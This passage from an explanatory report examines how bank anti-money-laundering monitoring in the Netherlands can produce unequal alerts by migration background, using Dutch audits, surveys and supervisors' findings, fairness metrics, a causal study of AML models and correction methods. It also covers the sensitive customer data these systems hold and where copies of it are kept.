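A short formula covers the cases in between. Let R be the review rate in group B divided by the rate in group A. Since the true rates are equal, the ratio of the recorded rates is also R. If the bank sets next year's review rates in proportion to the recorded rates raised to the power k, the new ratio is

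R′ = Rᵏ.

With k = 1, a ratio of 3 stays at 3. With k = 2, it rises to 9 after one year and 81 after two. With k = ½, it falls to about 1.7 after one year and 1.3 after two, so the gap closes over time. A fixed alert threshold can act like a high value of k, because a small difference in scores may determine whether someone is reviewed at all.

The bank finds 12 launderers under every method in the table. A manager who tracks only the number of cases found, or the share of reviews that lead to one, would see no difference between equal treatment and a system that never reviews 90% of the customers. But under the most extreme method, almost a quarter of the honest customers in group B would face a review each year.

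These calculations show how a gap can persist without any difference in behaviour. Whether this happens at a real bank depends on how the bank chooses what to review and how to label it. None of the Dutch investigations described below inspected a bank's training data.

### Why a report is a poor label

The example assumed that reviews always reach the right answer, but in practice a report to the authorities records an analyst's suspicion. The Algemene Rekenkamer illustrates this with invented reports modelled on real ones, because the contents of the FIU's database are a state secret. In one, a customer deposits €19,000 in cash that he or she says came from wedding gifts. The bank acknowledges that such gifts are not unusual in the customer's culture, but still reports the deposits because it cannot rule out laundering.

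In another, a woman receives about €150 through payment requests and says that relatives are contributing to her sister's operation in Iraq. She stops answering the bank's questions and provides no documents, so the bank closes her account and files a report. If the bank later trained a model on its reports, both customers would probably count as examples of laundering.

Mistakes of this kind can widen the gap. Suppose that in the first year of the example, analysts wrongly report 5% of the innocent people they review in group A and 10% in group B, perhaps because newcomers find it harder to produce the right documents. That adds about 90 false reports in A and 60 in B. The recorded rate becomes 0.11% in A and 0.63% in B, almost six times as high. Training only on reviewed customers would no longer fix the problem, because about 5.5% of reviews in A and 10.5% in B end in a report.

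Many reports are not about a suspected launderer. About 36% of the reports that the Algemene Rekenkamer examined related to fraud, and most of these concerned the victim. In another of its invented cases, a bank suspects that a woman from Romania is a victim of sexual exploitation, reports her and closes her account. A bank that labelled every reported customer as a criminal would train its model to flag people who resemble victims.

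Feedback from the FIU would help, but its labels are also imprecise. The FIU combines reports into files and gives each file a label such as "laundering", although some of the reports in it may concern something else. In its annual figures, the FIU then counts every report in a "laundering" file as laundering. The resulting share of suspicious transactions linked to laundering varies between 33% and 67% from year to year, which may partly reflect how many laundering files the FIU takes up.

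### What Dutch customers report

The Dutch finance ministry commissioned the 2024 survey after hearing that some citizens, particularly Muslims, felt discriminated against by banks. KPMG surveyed an online panel and interviewed citizens, supervisors and representatives of civil society and the financial sector. The study covered perceived discrimination, meaning that people themselves attributed unfair treatment to negative attitudes towards their group, but did not examine its causes.

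Of 2,498 respondents who had dealt with a bank or payment firm in the previous two years, 264 reported discrimination or were unsure whether they had experienced it. Hollander and van Werkhooven (2025), in *Ervaren discriminatie bij dienstverlening door banken en betaalinstellingen*, repeated the survey for the ministry and separated the two groups. After weighting the 2024 answers to match the population, they found that 6.5% reported discrimination and 3.2% were unsure. KPMG's headline that almost one in ten citizens experienced discrimination is therefore true only of people with recent contact, and only if it includes those who were unsure.

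The EU's fundamental rights agency counts 124 people with a non-western migration background and 70 with no migration background among the 264 people in its *Database 2012-2024 on anti-Muslim hatred*. The repeat survey allows a comparison of rates, again including people who were unsure.

| Respondents with recent contact | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.7% | 7.4% |
| No migration background | 6% | 5% |
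| European migration background | 11% | 9% |
| Non-European migration background | 21% | 16% |

People with a non-European background were therefore about three times as likely to report discrimination in both years. The subgroup figures are probably rough. In the 2025 results, for example, every age group lies below the overall average, which is impossible with consistent weighting. A separate regression analysis found that migration background and younger age were each linked to perceived discrimination, but sex, education and income were not.

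The surveys cover far more than money laundering checks. Among the 201 people in 2025 who reported discrimination or were unsure, 45% cited age, 45% their financial situation and 39% their migration background or nationality. Respondents could give more than one reason. Only 13% said the incident arose when the bank asked about a payment, while 20% had been applying for or changing a mortgage. One respondent complained that a bank had refused a short-term loan because the applicant was 70.

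Excessive checking was nevertheless the behaviour people complained about most often in both surveys. One man told KPMG that his Russian wife had to explain her relationship with a supermarket and prove that a payment was for groceries. KPMG suggests that the rules on high-risk countries and sanctions may partly explain why people with a non-western background or Russian nationality report more discrimination.

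Customers may perceive more or less discrimination than actually occurs. KPMG points out that someone refused a loan for poor creditworthiness may feel discriminated against even though the bank applied an objective standard. But customers cannot see how often a bank questions other people, so they may not notice indirect discrimination. The Dutch banking association's study, NVB (2024), also distinguishes between perceived and actual discrimination. Neither survey can measure how many alerts each group receives.

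### ING's apology and the supervisors' findings

In an open letter in May 2025, ING chief executive Peter Jacobs apologised for the way the bank asked questions during checks for money laundering and terrorist financing. DutchNews.nl's *ING apologises for discriminatory impact of anti-fraud checks* (2025) reports that ING's own research had shown that its methods contributed to the discriminatory impact.

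ING also admitted that it had overlooked cultural customs, such as the use of cash during religious holidays. A sudden cash deposit may be normal for a mosque during Ramadan, even if it looks odd compared with the rest of the year. The bank promised to adapt its services for social and religious organisations. According to DutchNews.nl, ING apologised for how it questions customers. The article does not mention an algorithm as the cause.

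For *Discriminatie Bewust Tegengaan* (2025), 26 banks and 13 payment firms answered a questionnaire from the Dutch central bank (DNB) about what they were doing to address discrimination in their checks on money laundering and sanctions. The results are self-reported, and DNB does not enforce the ban on discrimination.

Most banks had assessed the risk of discrimination across 13 processes, from identity checks to transaction monitoring. They most often rated enhanced due diligence (the stricter checks on high-risk customers) and communication with customers as high risk. They based these ratings partly on whether a process relied on human judgement or automation. DNB considers this inadequate, because algorithms can also be biased, depending on their design and the choice of data. A bank that treats automation as safe could overlook the training problem described above.

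Just under half of the banks had taken no measures based on their risk assessment. The others mostly improved their letters, trained staff or added rules against discrimination to their policies. DNB welcomes better communication but warns that it does not control risks that arise before the bank contacts a customer, such as the risk of a skewed alert.

Half of the banks had also examined whether their risk appetite, the amount of risk they are willing to accept, could have discriminatory effects. Some wrongly assumed that excluding customers under the anti-money-laundering law could never be discriminatory. The law does not require banks to exclude whole sectors, and DNB considers such exclusions undesirable.

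The Dutch conduct supervisor, the Autoriteit Financiële Markten (AFM), examined five banks more closely for *Tegengaan van discriminatie door banken* (2026). The banks rated their own efforts against discrimination on five points, and the AFM checked the ratings against documents and during office visits. Directors told the AFM that they had first seen discrimination as misconduct by individuals and later learned that it could also result from their own decisions and the design of their processes.

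The AFM found that discrimination is hard to detect, partly because the people affected rarely complain. It also warns that AI can adopt and amplify existing inequalities. The warning is plausible and fits the calculations above, but the AFM gives no example of a model that did so. Both supervisors studied how banks manage the risk, but neither published alert rates for different groups.

### The audit of reports to the FIU

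The Dutch figure closest to an outcome of monitoring comes from the Algemene Rekenkamer, which examined 1,015 reports that eight banks had filed with the FIU. The reports were registered in 2023 and sampled according to the banks' relative size. The auditors checked people's names in 217 reports that banks had filed because they suspected laundering. In 61.8% of these, the person had a foreign-sounding name. Most such names were linked to countries in the Middle East and Eastern Europe.

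This figure is uncertain because two parts of the method are unexplained. The auditors classed 56.2% of the reports they examined as suspected laundering, which would be about 570 of the 1,015, but neither the chapter on these reports nor the appendix on methods explains how they arrived at 217. They also do not say who decided whether a name sounded foreign, or by what criteria. If the 217 reports were a random selection, sampling error alone would put the true share between roughly 55% and 68%. Any errors in classifying the names would add to that uncertainty.

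The auditors compared the figure with national migration statistics. In the Netherlands, 16.2% of the population was born abroad. Another 6.3% have one parent who was born abroad, and 5.3% have two. Together, these groups make up 27.8% of the population, less than half the share in the reports.

The difference per person is larger than these percentages suggest. If s is the share of reports about a group and b is its share of the population, then the number of reports per person in that group, relative to everyone else, is

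(s / b) / ((1 − s) / (1 − b)).

With s = 61.8% and b = 27.8%, the result is 4.2. But a foreign-sounding name is not the same as a migration background. A Belgian migrant may have a name that sounds Dutch, while the grandchild of Turkish migrants may have a Turkish surname but count as having no migration background in these statistics. If 35% of the population had foreign-sounding names, the ratio would be 3.0, and if only 20% did, it would be 6.5. The difference in definition therefore probably doesn't explain the overrepresentation, but it does make its size uncertain.

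The count is also of reports rather than people, and one customer may appear more than once because banks sometimes file follow-up reports. And the customers of these eight banks may differ from the population as a whole.

### Other explanations for the figure

The Netherlands Court of Audit could not explain the overrepresentation and said it might or might not be a sign of discrimination. Some of it probably follows from the law, since banks have to apply sanctions and take account of high-risk countries. That would help explain reports about people with links to those countries, but the auditors doubted that it could explain the entire difference.

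Real differences in risk are also possible. Labour exploitation may involve migrant workers from certain countries more often, and a bank that detects it will report more people with foreign names. The mix of economic sectors may also contribute. The auditors found a higher share of foreign-sounding names in reports about people working in care, prostitution, the car trade, transport and online gambling, among other sectors, and a lower share in reports about crypto trading. They did not publish a comparison that held sector, cash use and foreign payments constant, so the figure cannot show whether similar customers with different names are reported at different rates.

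Banks could justify checking some groups more than others if the checks were based on actual risk and demonstrably worked. The Netherlands Court of Audit concluded that nobody knows whether the heavily scrutinised groups present a higher risk. The number of reports cannot establish this, because it depends partly on whom banks choose to examine.

Pressure from the supervisor, DNB, may also have played a role. DNB acknowledged that it had contributed to a risk-averse attitude among banks that led them to do more checks than necessary. An analyst who fears criticism for missing a case may report a customer whose explanation is plausible but incomplete. This caution would affect customers with family abroad more if they more often have to give explanations that are hard to document.

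None of these explanations requires a machine-learning model, and the audit could not test whether the banks used one without knowing their criteria. A count of reports also cannot show at which step a difference arises. If people with foreign-sounding names were 4.2 times as likely to appear in a report, they might have been 4.2 times as likely to trigger an alert, with analysts treating all alerts alike. Or they might have been 2.1 times as likely to trigger an alert and then twice as likely to be reported. Telling these possibilities apart would require records of alerts, including those that analysts dismissed.

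The Dutch figures also cannot be applied directly to other countries. Dutch banks report "unusual" rather than suspicious transactions, so their reports may include more customers whom banks elsewhere would not report. But the overlap between risk factors and migration probably exists elsewhere too, because other banks face the same international lists of high-risk countries.

### Mosques, churches and restaurants

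The Algemene Rekenkamer also compared how banks treated different kinds of organisation. It interviewed umbrella bodies for mosques, migrant churches, and Catholic and Protestant churches. All of them had experienced checks with serious consequences, but for the Catholic and Protestant churches these checks were mostly in the past. Their banks now mainly asked questions when a church's board members changed.

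Mosques still often had to explain where their money came from and what it was for. Cash and foreign payments could not fully explain this, because the questions also covered domestic transactions unrelated to cash collections. The auditors saw the difference in treatment as a sign of discrimination. Migrant churches mainly struggled to open accounts, and suspected this was because of their links with high-risk countries. One interviewee told KPMG that an organisation managed to open an account after nominally adding native Dutch people to its board.

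Restaurants and other hospitality businesses handle a lot of cash and belong to a sector with an increased risk of laundering, but 70% of the 149 owners interviewed said their bank had not checked them. Almost all the checks on the others were requests for information, and nearly half of those requests followed a cash deposit. The owners said a short verbal explanation was enough. In one of the auditors' fictionalised cases, however, an owner with a branch in Turkey faced repeated questions about payments there, despite more than 20 years with the same bank.

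The comparison suggests that banks do not respond to cash in the same way everywhere, but it has weaknesses. The auditors themselves approached the restaurant owners, whereas people in the other groups volunteered, and those with bad experiences were probably more willing to do so. A questionnaire among religious institutions drew too few responses to support firm conclusions. The auditors also had only the organisations' accounts and could not check what had triggered the banks' questions.

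### Refused and closed accounts

Some customers lose their accounts after the checks. In another fictionalised case from the Algemene Rekenkamer, a mosque transfers money to its umbrella organisation for a fundraising campaign, and the bank writes to ask for an explanation. The volunteers on the board see the letter a week late and miss the deadline. The bank blocks the account for a month, and board members pay the staff's salaries with their own money.

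National figures on refusals are less informative. About 25% of applications for new accounts in 2024 were either refused by the bank or left unfinished by the applicant. The auditors traced the rise in unfinished applications to specific banks under orders from DNB to repair their controls. The published totals do not include applicants' backgrounds, so they cannot show whether banks refuse some groups more often than others.

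Closing accounts can also leave lasting errors in a bank's data. When the bank closes an innocent customer's account, it no longer sees the later payments and documents that might have shown the suspicion was wrong. Its report on the customer may remain in its records as an apparent success, and a model trained on those records would give higher risk scores to customers with similar payments.

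## Measuring and reducing unequal alerts

A bank that wants to know whether its alerts are fair must first decide what should be equal between groups. Fairness has several reasonable definitions, and a system that satisfies one will usually violate another.

### Four definitions of equality

In the formulas below, A is a customer's group. Y is 1 if the customer is a launderer and 0 otherwise, and Ŷ is 1 if the system raises an alert on the customer and 0 otherwise. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the probability of an alert for a member of group a.

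Equal alert rates, also known as demographic parity, mean that the same share of each group triggers an alert:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).

A bank can check this without knowing who launders money, but the measure ignores whether the alerts are correct. A refinement called conditional parity compares only customers who share a legitimate characteristic. *Bias, Fairness, and Accountability with AI and ML Algorithms* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a review by staff of the American bank Wells Fargo, gives the example of loan applicants with the same credit score. In transaction monitoring, a bank could compare restaurants only with other restaurants.

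Equal error rates, or equalised odds, mean that recall and the false positive rate are the same in both groups:

A monitoring tool satisfies equalized odds if it flags customers in groups a and b at the same rate among those who launder money (Y = 1), and also at the same rate among those who don't (Y = 0). If Ŷ = 1 means the tool raises an alert and A is the customer's group, the condition is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1.

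Innocent customers (y = 0) then face the same risk of an alert in either group, and launderers (y = 1) have the same chance of being caught.

Equal precision means that an alert is equally likely to be correct in both groups:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b).

Counterfactual fairness looks at one customer instead of group averages. The decision should stay the same if that customer had belonged to the other group:

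Ŷ(A ← a) = Ŷ(A ← b).

Here A ← a means setting the group to a and changing everything that depends on the group. Nobody can observe the same customer with a different origin, so this definition requires assumptions about what origin influences.

### Why the definitions conflict

Suppose two groups of 10,000 customers each have true laundering rates of 1% and 2%. The system has 70% recall and a 3% false positive rate in both groups, so it meets the criterion of equal error rates.

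| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Launderers | 100 | 200 |
| Launderers found | 70 | 140 |
| Innocent customers with an alert | 297 | 294 |
| All alerts | 367 | 434 |
| Alert rate | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| Precision | 19% | 32% |

Alert rates and precision both differ between the groups. Members of group 1 could complain that 81% of the alerts about them are false, compared with 68% in group 2.

If the bank raises precision in group 1 to 32% while still finding 70 launderers, it has to cut the false alerts there from 297 to 147, which lowers the false positive rate to 1.5%. Precision and recall are then equal across the two groups, but innocent customers in group 2 are twice as likely to face an alert as those in group 1.

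This follows from a formula that Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, use to explain the conflict. If p is the share of launderers in a group, r is recall and q is precision, then the false positive rate is

f = p / (1 − p) × (1 − q) / q × r.

If r and q are the same in both groups, only p can make f differ, and the group with the larger share of launderers has the higher false positive rate. The false positive rates are equal only if both groups have the same share of launderers or the system raises no false alerts.

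For honest customers, the false positive rate is the most relevant of these measures, because it is their risk of an unjustified alert. It is also fairly easy to estimate, since launderers are so rare. If the bank wrongly counted the 30 launderers it missed in group 1 as innocent, its estimate would only fall from 3.00% to 2.99%. Recall is much harder to estimate because it depends on how many launderers the bank missed. The estimate of precision depends on whether analysts judged the alerts correctly.

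### Direct and indirect effects

The group measures don't show why a gap exists. A model might flag customers from one country more often because it uses country as an input, or because those customers make more of the payments it scores as risky. Analysts can use causal analysis to try to separate these two causes.

Let R(a, b) be the alert rate when the model receives country a as an input, together with the behaviour customers would show if they came from country b. With b as the reference country, the effects of changing the country to a are

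total effect = R(a, a) − R(b, b),

direct effect = R(a, b) − R(b, b),

indirect effect = R(a, a) − R(a, b).

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Suppose a model flags 2% of customers from the reference country. If changing only their country increases this to 3%, the direct effect is one percentage point. If also changing their behaviour to what is typical of the new country increases it to 5%, the indirect effect is two points and the total effect is three.

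A bank can defend an indirect effect more easily than a direct one, since it has a reason to look at behaviour. But an indirect effect is not automatically lawful. A rule about cash can be indirect discrimination even if the model has no data on where a customer comes from.

### An experiment with three models

*Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (Multerer, Inchingolo et al., 2026) applies this analysis to models that detect money laundering. The researchers, from the Swiss institute IDSIA and the bank UBS, know of no earlier causal study of such models. They used simulated data from IBM because real transactions are confidential. The data contain 5,078,345 transactions between 515,088 accounts over 18 days, and 5,177 of the transactions (0.1%) are labelled as laundering.

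The simulation does not include countries, so the researchers inferred them from the names of the banks. Where a name gave no clue, they used the currency in which the bank most often sent money. The country names are therefore only labels, and the results say nothing about real countries. The researchers also gave each account an activity score:

activity = log(number of transactions + 1) + log(volume in thousands of dollars + 1).

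They assumed that country influences activity and that both influence the model's decision. Country explained about 9% of the variation in activity.

They then trained three models with and without these features. XGBoost combines many small decision trees and does not use the network of payments. GNN-GIN and GNN-PNA are two types of graph neural network. The F1 score in the table is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

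| Model | Country and activity included? | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | No | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| XGBoost | Yes | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| GNN-GIN | No | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| GNN-GIN | Yes | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| GNN-PNA | No | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| GNN-PNA | Yes | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The new features helped every model, but GNN-GIN gained far more than the other two. GNN-PNA without them was more accurate than GNN-GIN with them.

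To measure the effect of country, the researchers compared 21 sending countries with the United States. They divided each effect by the share of transactions the model flagged when the sending country was set to the United States. The paper gives these shares without a unit. GNN-PNA has the lowest, at 0.035, followed by GNN-GIN at 0.093 and XGBoost at 0.248. They are almost certainly percentages, because XGBoost's precision was 14%. If it had flagged 24.8% of transactions when only about 0.1% were laundering, its precision could not have been much above 0.4%.

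An effect of 0.5 in the next table means 50% more alerts than in the American scenario. The median direct and indirect effects need not add up to the median total.

| Model | Median total effect | Median direct effect | Median indirect effect | Range of direct effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.49 | −0.01 | 0.51 | −0.53 to 0.43 |
| GNN-GIN | −0.22 | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.79 to 5.90 |
| GNN-PNA | −0.06 | 0.09 | −0.15 | −0.14 to 0.46 |

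XGBoost raised about 50% more alerts for a typical country than for the United States, almost entirely because of differences in activity. GNN-GIN depended most directly on country. The median direct effect was small, but the effects varied widely between countries.

The value of 5.90 is for accounts labelled Saudi Arabia. Changing only the country label made GNN-GIN flag almost seven times as many transactions. In the simulation, 0.45% of transactions from these accounts were laundering, compared with 0.10% for American accounts, so the model had probably picked up a real difference in its data. That difference cannot explain the direct effect of 1.71 for France, which had the same 0.10% laundering rate as American accounts.

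Multerer and colleagues see a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because the model that gained most from the new features also depended most directly on country. However, three models are too few to establish a general pattern. The most accurate model, GNN-PNA, showed only small effects, so a better model may sometimes improve both accuracy and fairness.

But GNN-PNA may depend on country more than these effects suggest. Setting the sending country to the United States changed its decision on 0.14% of transactions, yet it flagged only 0.035% after the change. If both figures cover the same transactions, it originally flagged at least 0.105%, so the number of alerts fell by at least two-thirds. The small effects mean that replacing one country with another for all senders made little difference, not that the model ignored differences between countries.

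The split between direct and indirect effects also depends on the assumed causal model. Multerer and colleagues had inferred countries from bank names and currencies, but when they changed country and activity, they left currencies and bank identities as they were. A model could therefore still have detected a sender's original country. The researchers acknowledge that country probably influences other features too, and that a different causal model could give different results.

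### Removing features and reweighting data

*Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025) divides corrections into three types: changing the data before training, changing the training itself, and adjusting the model's output. The simplest correction is to remove a feature such as country.

In the simulation, both models found less laundering without the country and activity features. For every 1,000 laundering transactions, GNN-GIN found 450 and raised about 700 false alerts with the features, but found 280 and raised almost 1,600 false alerts without them. GNN-PNA found 560 with the features. Without them, it found 510 and raised slightly fewer false alerts. The two features were added together, so the effect of removing country alone is unknown.

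Removing a feature does not always reduce unfairness. Pombal and colleagues, most of whom worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested this in 2022 on more than 500,000 applications for accounts at a large European bank, about 1% of which were fraudulent. They assigned each applicant to an artificial group, which let them control how group membership was related to fraud.

In one test, the researchers gave one group two or four times the fraud rate of the other. Models then flagged more innocent people in the group with more fraud and missed fewer of its fraudsters. Either hiding group membership from the models or equalising the groups' fraud rates was enough to balance the error rates. But the researchers had linked group membership only to fraud, so the other features contained no strong proxies for it, whereas a bank's payment data contain proxies for nationality.

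In another test, both groups had the same fraud rate, but two added features made fraud easier to recognise in one group. In the other group, the models flagged more innocent people and missed more fraud. Balancing the fraud rates could not help because they were already equal. Hiding group membership widened the gap in false positives, probably because the models could no longer rely on the two features only for the group where they were informative.

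The experiment also showed why a bank should not rely on a single test of a small group. When group membership was unrelated to everything else, models treated the groups equally on average, but individual models could still be unfair. With one group making up 1% of applicants, chance differences in the data could make a model unfair to either group.

Reweighting keeps the features but changes how much each training example counts. A standard formula gives an example from group a with label y the weight

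w(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y).

The hypothetical bank has 90,000 customers in group A and 10,000 in group B. It found nine launderers in A and three in B only because it reviewed B more often. Each launderer in A receives a weight of 1.2 and each one in B a weight of 0.4. The nine in A then count as 10.8 cases and the three in B as 1.2, so both groups have a rate of 0.012%.

This corrects the skew because the true rates were equal. If group B really had twice the laundering rate, the same formula would erase that difference and the model might miss launderers. The bank cannot tell from its records alone which situation it is in. Zhou and colleagues also warn that suppressing, relabelling or reweighting data can have consequences that are hard to foresee and is likely to conflict with legal requirements.

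### Constraints and separate thresholds

A bank can also penalise unequal treatment while the model is being trained. The model normally minimises its prediction errors, or loss. One approach that Zhou and colleagues describe adds a penalty for the gap in alert rates:

loss + λ × (P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b))².

If λ is zero, the gap in alert rates has no effect on the model. A higher λ allows more errors in exchange for a narrower gap. The bank could instead use the gap in false positive rates in the formula. This choice matters because, if the groups have different laundering rates, forcing their alert rates together means missing more launderers in one group or flagging more innocent people in the other.

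Jensen and Iosifidis mention a different approach called adversarial learning. A second model learns to identify each customer's group from the first model's predictions, and the first model learns to make this difficult while still predicting well.

Both methods require each customer's group in the training data, but not for new customers. Even using group data for training may be unlawful. Zhou and colleagues, who write mainly about lending, state that American consumer banks may not use protected attributes to train models or make decisions.

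A bank can set a separate alert threshold for each group without changing the model. If innocent people in one group face too many alerts, the bank raises the score at which the system flags members of that group. This can equalise false positive rates quite precisely, but it usually lowers recall in that group. The bank could keep the total number of alerts constant by lowering the threshold for everyone else.

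Separate thresholds raise a greater legal problem, because the bank must know each customer's group when it decides whether to raise an alert. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), which ruled against ING, explains in *Toetsingskader risicoprofilering* (2025) that Dutch rules always prohibit using ethnicity as a criterion in a risk profile. Separate thresholds by ethnicity would therefore be very hard to defend in the Netherlands, even if the bank meant to protect a minority.

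### Repairing labels with random reviews

The corrections described so far use labels that may be wrong. A bank can collect better labels by reviewing a random sample of customers, whether or not they triggered an alert. It does not need to know anyone's ethnicity to do this.

Reviewing customers at random takes a lot of work for each launderer found. If 4% of alerts are true and 0.1% of all customers launder money, a bank will find on average 40 launderers by reviewing 1,000 alerts, but only one by reviewing 1,000 random customers. Measuring differences between groups takes even more work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 1% and 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, a bank needs about 2,300 random reviews per group. For rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, it needs about 23,500.

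The bank can reduce this cost by reviewing high-scoring customers more often, as long as every customer has some chance of selection and the bank records that chance. It then weights each reviewed customer by 1 divided by their probability of selection. Someone with a 1% chance stands for 100 similar customers, and someone with a 50% chance stands for two. The estimates are correct on average, but a single reviewed launderer who had a very low chance of selection can change them considerably.

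Random selection does not correct analysts' mistakes. To reduce them, the bank could have a second analyst assess the same file without seeing the customer's name or country of birth, though payment details may still reveal their background.

### Why banks often cannot measure the gap

Measuring alert rates by ethnicity or religion requires data that banks usually do not have. Zhou and colleagues explain that American banks are not allowed to collect protected attributes from loan applicants, except those seeking mortgages. To check their lending for discrimination, banks usually infer race and gender from names and addresses, a method that is inaccurate, especially for some racial groups.

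Such errors can make a real gap look smaller. Suppose two groups of equal size have alert rates of 2% and 4%, and the bank assigns 20% of each group to the other by mistake. The measured rates become 2.4% and 3.6%, so the ratio between them falls from 2 to 1.5. The errors can also make the gap look larger if the people whose names are easiest to classify also trigger the most alerts.

European privacy law treats data on ethnicity and religion as especially sensitive. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) regards fighting discrimination as a weighty public interest, but notes that it is disputed whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides a sufficient legal basis for collecting such data to do so. The EU's AI Act permits some research into discriminatory AI profiles, but the Institute thinks further legislation may be needed to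 cover every case. It advises organisations in doubt to consult the data protection authority.

This is difficult for banks because the Institute also expects organisations to check the outcomes of their risk profiles statistically. Privacy law protects customers by restricting banks from recording their religion, but the lack of records can also prevent customers from finding out that a bank checks one religious group more often.

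Researchers have a similar problem. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) reports no results by group because its simulated data contain no proxy for a protected attribute. The paper calls this a limitation.

Complaints are a poor measure of unequal treatment. In DNB's 2025 survey, two-thirds of the banks had received complaints about discrimination, up from half the year before, and a third of all discrimination complaints concerned checks for money laundering. Ten of the 13 payment firms had received none. DNB found this hard to reconcile with what it heard from society and suspected that customers may be reluctant to complain.

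Banks can run some tests for bias without knowing customers' ethnicity. They can change the country of birth or payment destination in a copy of a customer's record and see whether the model's decision changes. This shows whether the decision depends directly on these features. It does not show how many more alerts a group receives in practice, because group members may also differ in cash use, account age and other ways.

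A bank that obtains group data also has to choose the right comparison group. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens recommends comparing the people an organisation checked with everyone it could have checked. For fraud checks in one business sector, the comparison group is everyone in that sector. By this standard, the banks' own customers would have been a better reference group for the Netherlands Court of Audit than the whole Dutch population.

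### The Dutch test for justifying a risk profile

A gap in alerts is not necessarily unlawful. The Institute's framework sets out how an organisation should decide whether one is, and it gives banks' policies against money laundering as an example of where the rules apply. DNB found that indirect discrimination was the most widespread weakness in banks' approach and the hardest to address, and it recommends that banks use the framework.

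The framework covers risk profiling, which means selecting people for checks by general criteria without concrete information about an offence. The organisation first examines its criteria. It may never use ethnicity, skin colour, migration background or whether a name sounds non-Western. It may use nationality only if citizenship itself is relevant to the offence, as it can be for sanctions against a country. A statistical link between nationality and offences is not enough.

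Other criteria look neutral but are known proxies. The Institute's list includes postcode, income, language skills, a foreign place of birth, donations to a mosque and a recently issued citizen service number. Banks hold information similar to several of these. Using a proxy from the list creates a strong presumption of indirect discrimination, and the organisation then has to answer four questions.

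1. Does the profile serve a legitimate aim? Enforcing the law usually qualifies, so most profiles pass.
2. Is the profile suitable? It must find more offences than random checks would. The organisation should test it before it has consequences for anyone, and measure the contribution of each criterion separately.
3. Is it necessary? It is not if a reasonable alternative discriminates less, even if that alternative costs slightly more or works slightly less well.
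4. Is it proportionate? The organisation weighs the gain in effectiveness and the seriousness of the offence against the size of the disparity, the intrusiveness of the checks and the risk of stigmatising a group.

A checklist version, College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Toetsingskader Risicoprofilering* (2025), requires a substantial gain over random checks. An organisation that cannot answer all four questions convincingly and with supporting data should assume that the profile discriminates.

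The simulated models show how the third question could work. Adding country and activity doubled GNN-GIN's F1 score, but GNN-PNA scored higher without either feature, so a bank with access to both models would struggle to call GNN-GIN's use of country necessary. Adding the features to GNN-PNA raised its F1 score by only 0.02, and the Institute does not accept a small gain as proof of necessity.

The law requires banks to apply stricter checks for countries listed as high-risk. A rule about those countries therefore has a legal basis that a pattern a model has learned about some other country lacks. This requirement does not justify every check on people with links to a listed country.

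The second question is probably the hardest for banks because they can count reports, but not how many of them concerned actual laundering. If analysts are more suspicious of one group, counting reports as successes would make a profile that targets this group look effective. Random reviews would provide the comparison the Institute asks for, but the comparison would only be as reliable as analysts' ability to recognise laundering.

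According to the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, an organisation that cannot explain how a self-learning model selects people cannot justify the selection. This matters in a dispute because the burden of proof shifts to the bank once a customer presents facts that make unequal treatment plausible. A bank without group data or random reviews would have little evidence to defend itself with.

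## What customer data these tools expose and how it is protected

Monitoring systems hold very private information even if they have no field for it. Banks do not record their customers' religion, but payment records often reveal it, for example through weekly donations to a mosque or a yearly contribution to a church. Payments can also reveal a customer's links to a clinic, a trade union or a political party. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice treated data that indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation as sensitive, and the same reasoning probably applies to many payment histories.

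### What the system holds and creates

The file on a customer such as the small builder might contain the following.

| Data | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Identity data | Passport scan, birth date, address | Enough to impersonate the customer |
| Payments | A donation, a clinic's bill | Religion, health, political views |
| Links between accounts | Monthly transfers to a former partner | Family ties |
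| Outside information | A watchlist entry, a news article | Alleged crimes, sometimes a namesake's |
| Scores and alerts | A high risk score and its main causes | The bank's suspicion and what its system looks for |
| Case material | An analyst's notes, a draft report | That a confidential report exists or may follow |

Some of this data is about people who have never dealt with the bank. Every payment record includes the name of the other party, and ING asked one customer for his brother's address and date of birth.

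A thief can use a passport scan for fraud. A leaked suspicious activity report can warn a launderer, or attach suspicion to an innocent person who never knew the report existed. American institutions filed more than 4.1 million of these reports in 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), and banks, savings associations and credit unions filed more than half of them.

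### Where the copies go

Data scientists copy years of payment records and the outcomes of past investigations to train a model. Developers may also copy live records into a test system, because invented data seldom contain the odd values that break software. Suppliers and cloud services hold further copies. These arrangements are typical, but they differ between banks.

| Copy | Contents | Who may be able to read it |
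|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring system | Payments, scores, open alerts | Analysts, database administrators |
| Training data | Years of payments with past outcomes | Data scientists and contractors |
| Test system | All or part of the live records | Developers, outside testers |
| Identity-check supplier | Document scans, photographs | The supplier's staff and subcontractors |
| Cloud storage | Any of the above | Bank staff with a login, and the provider if it holds the encryption keys |
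| LLM prompts | Extracts from a case, a draft report | Staff who can see the chat history, and the vendor if it keeps logs |
| Backups and logs | Older versions of everything | System administrators |

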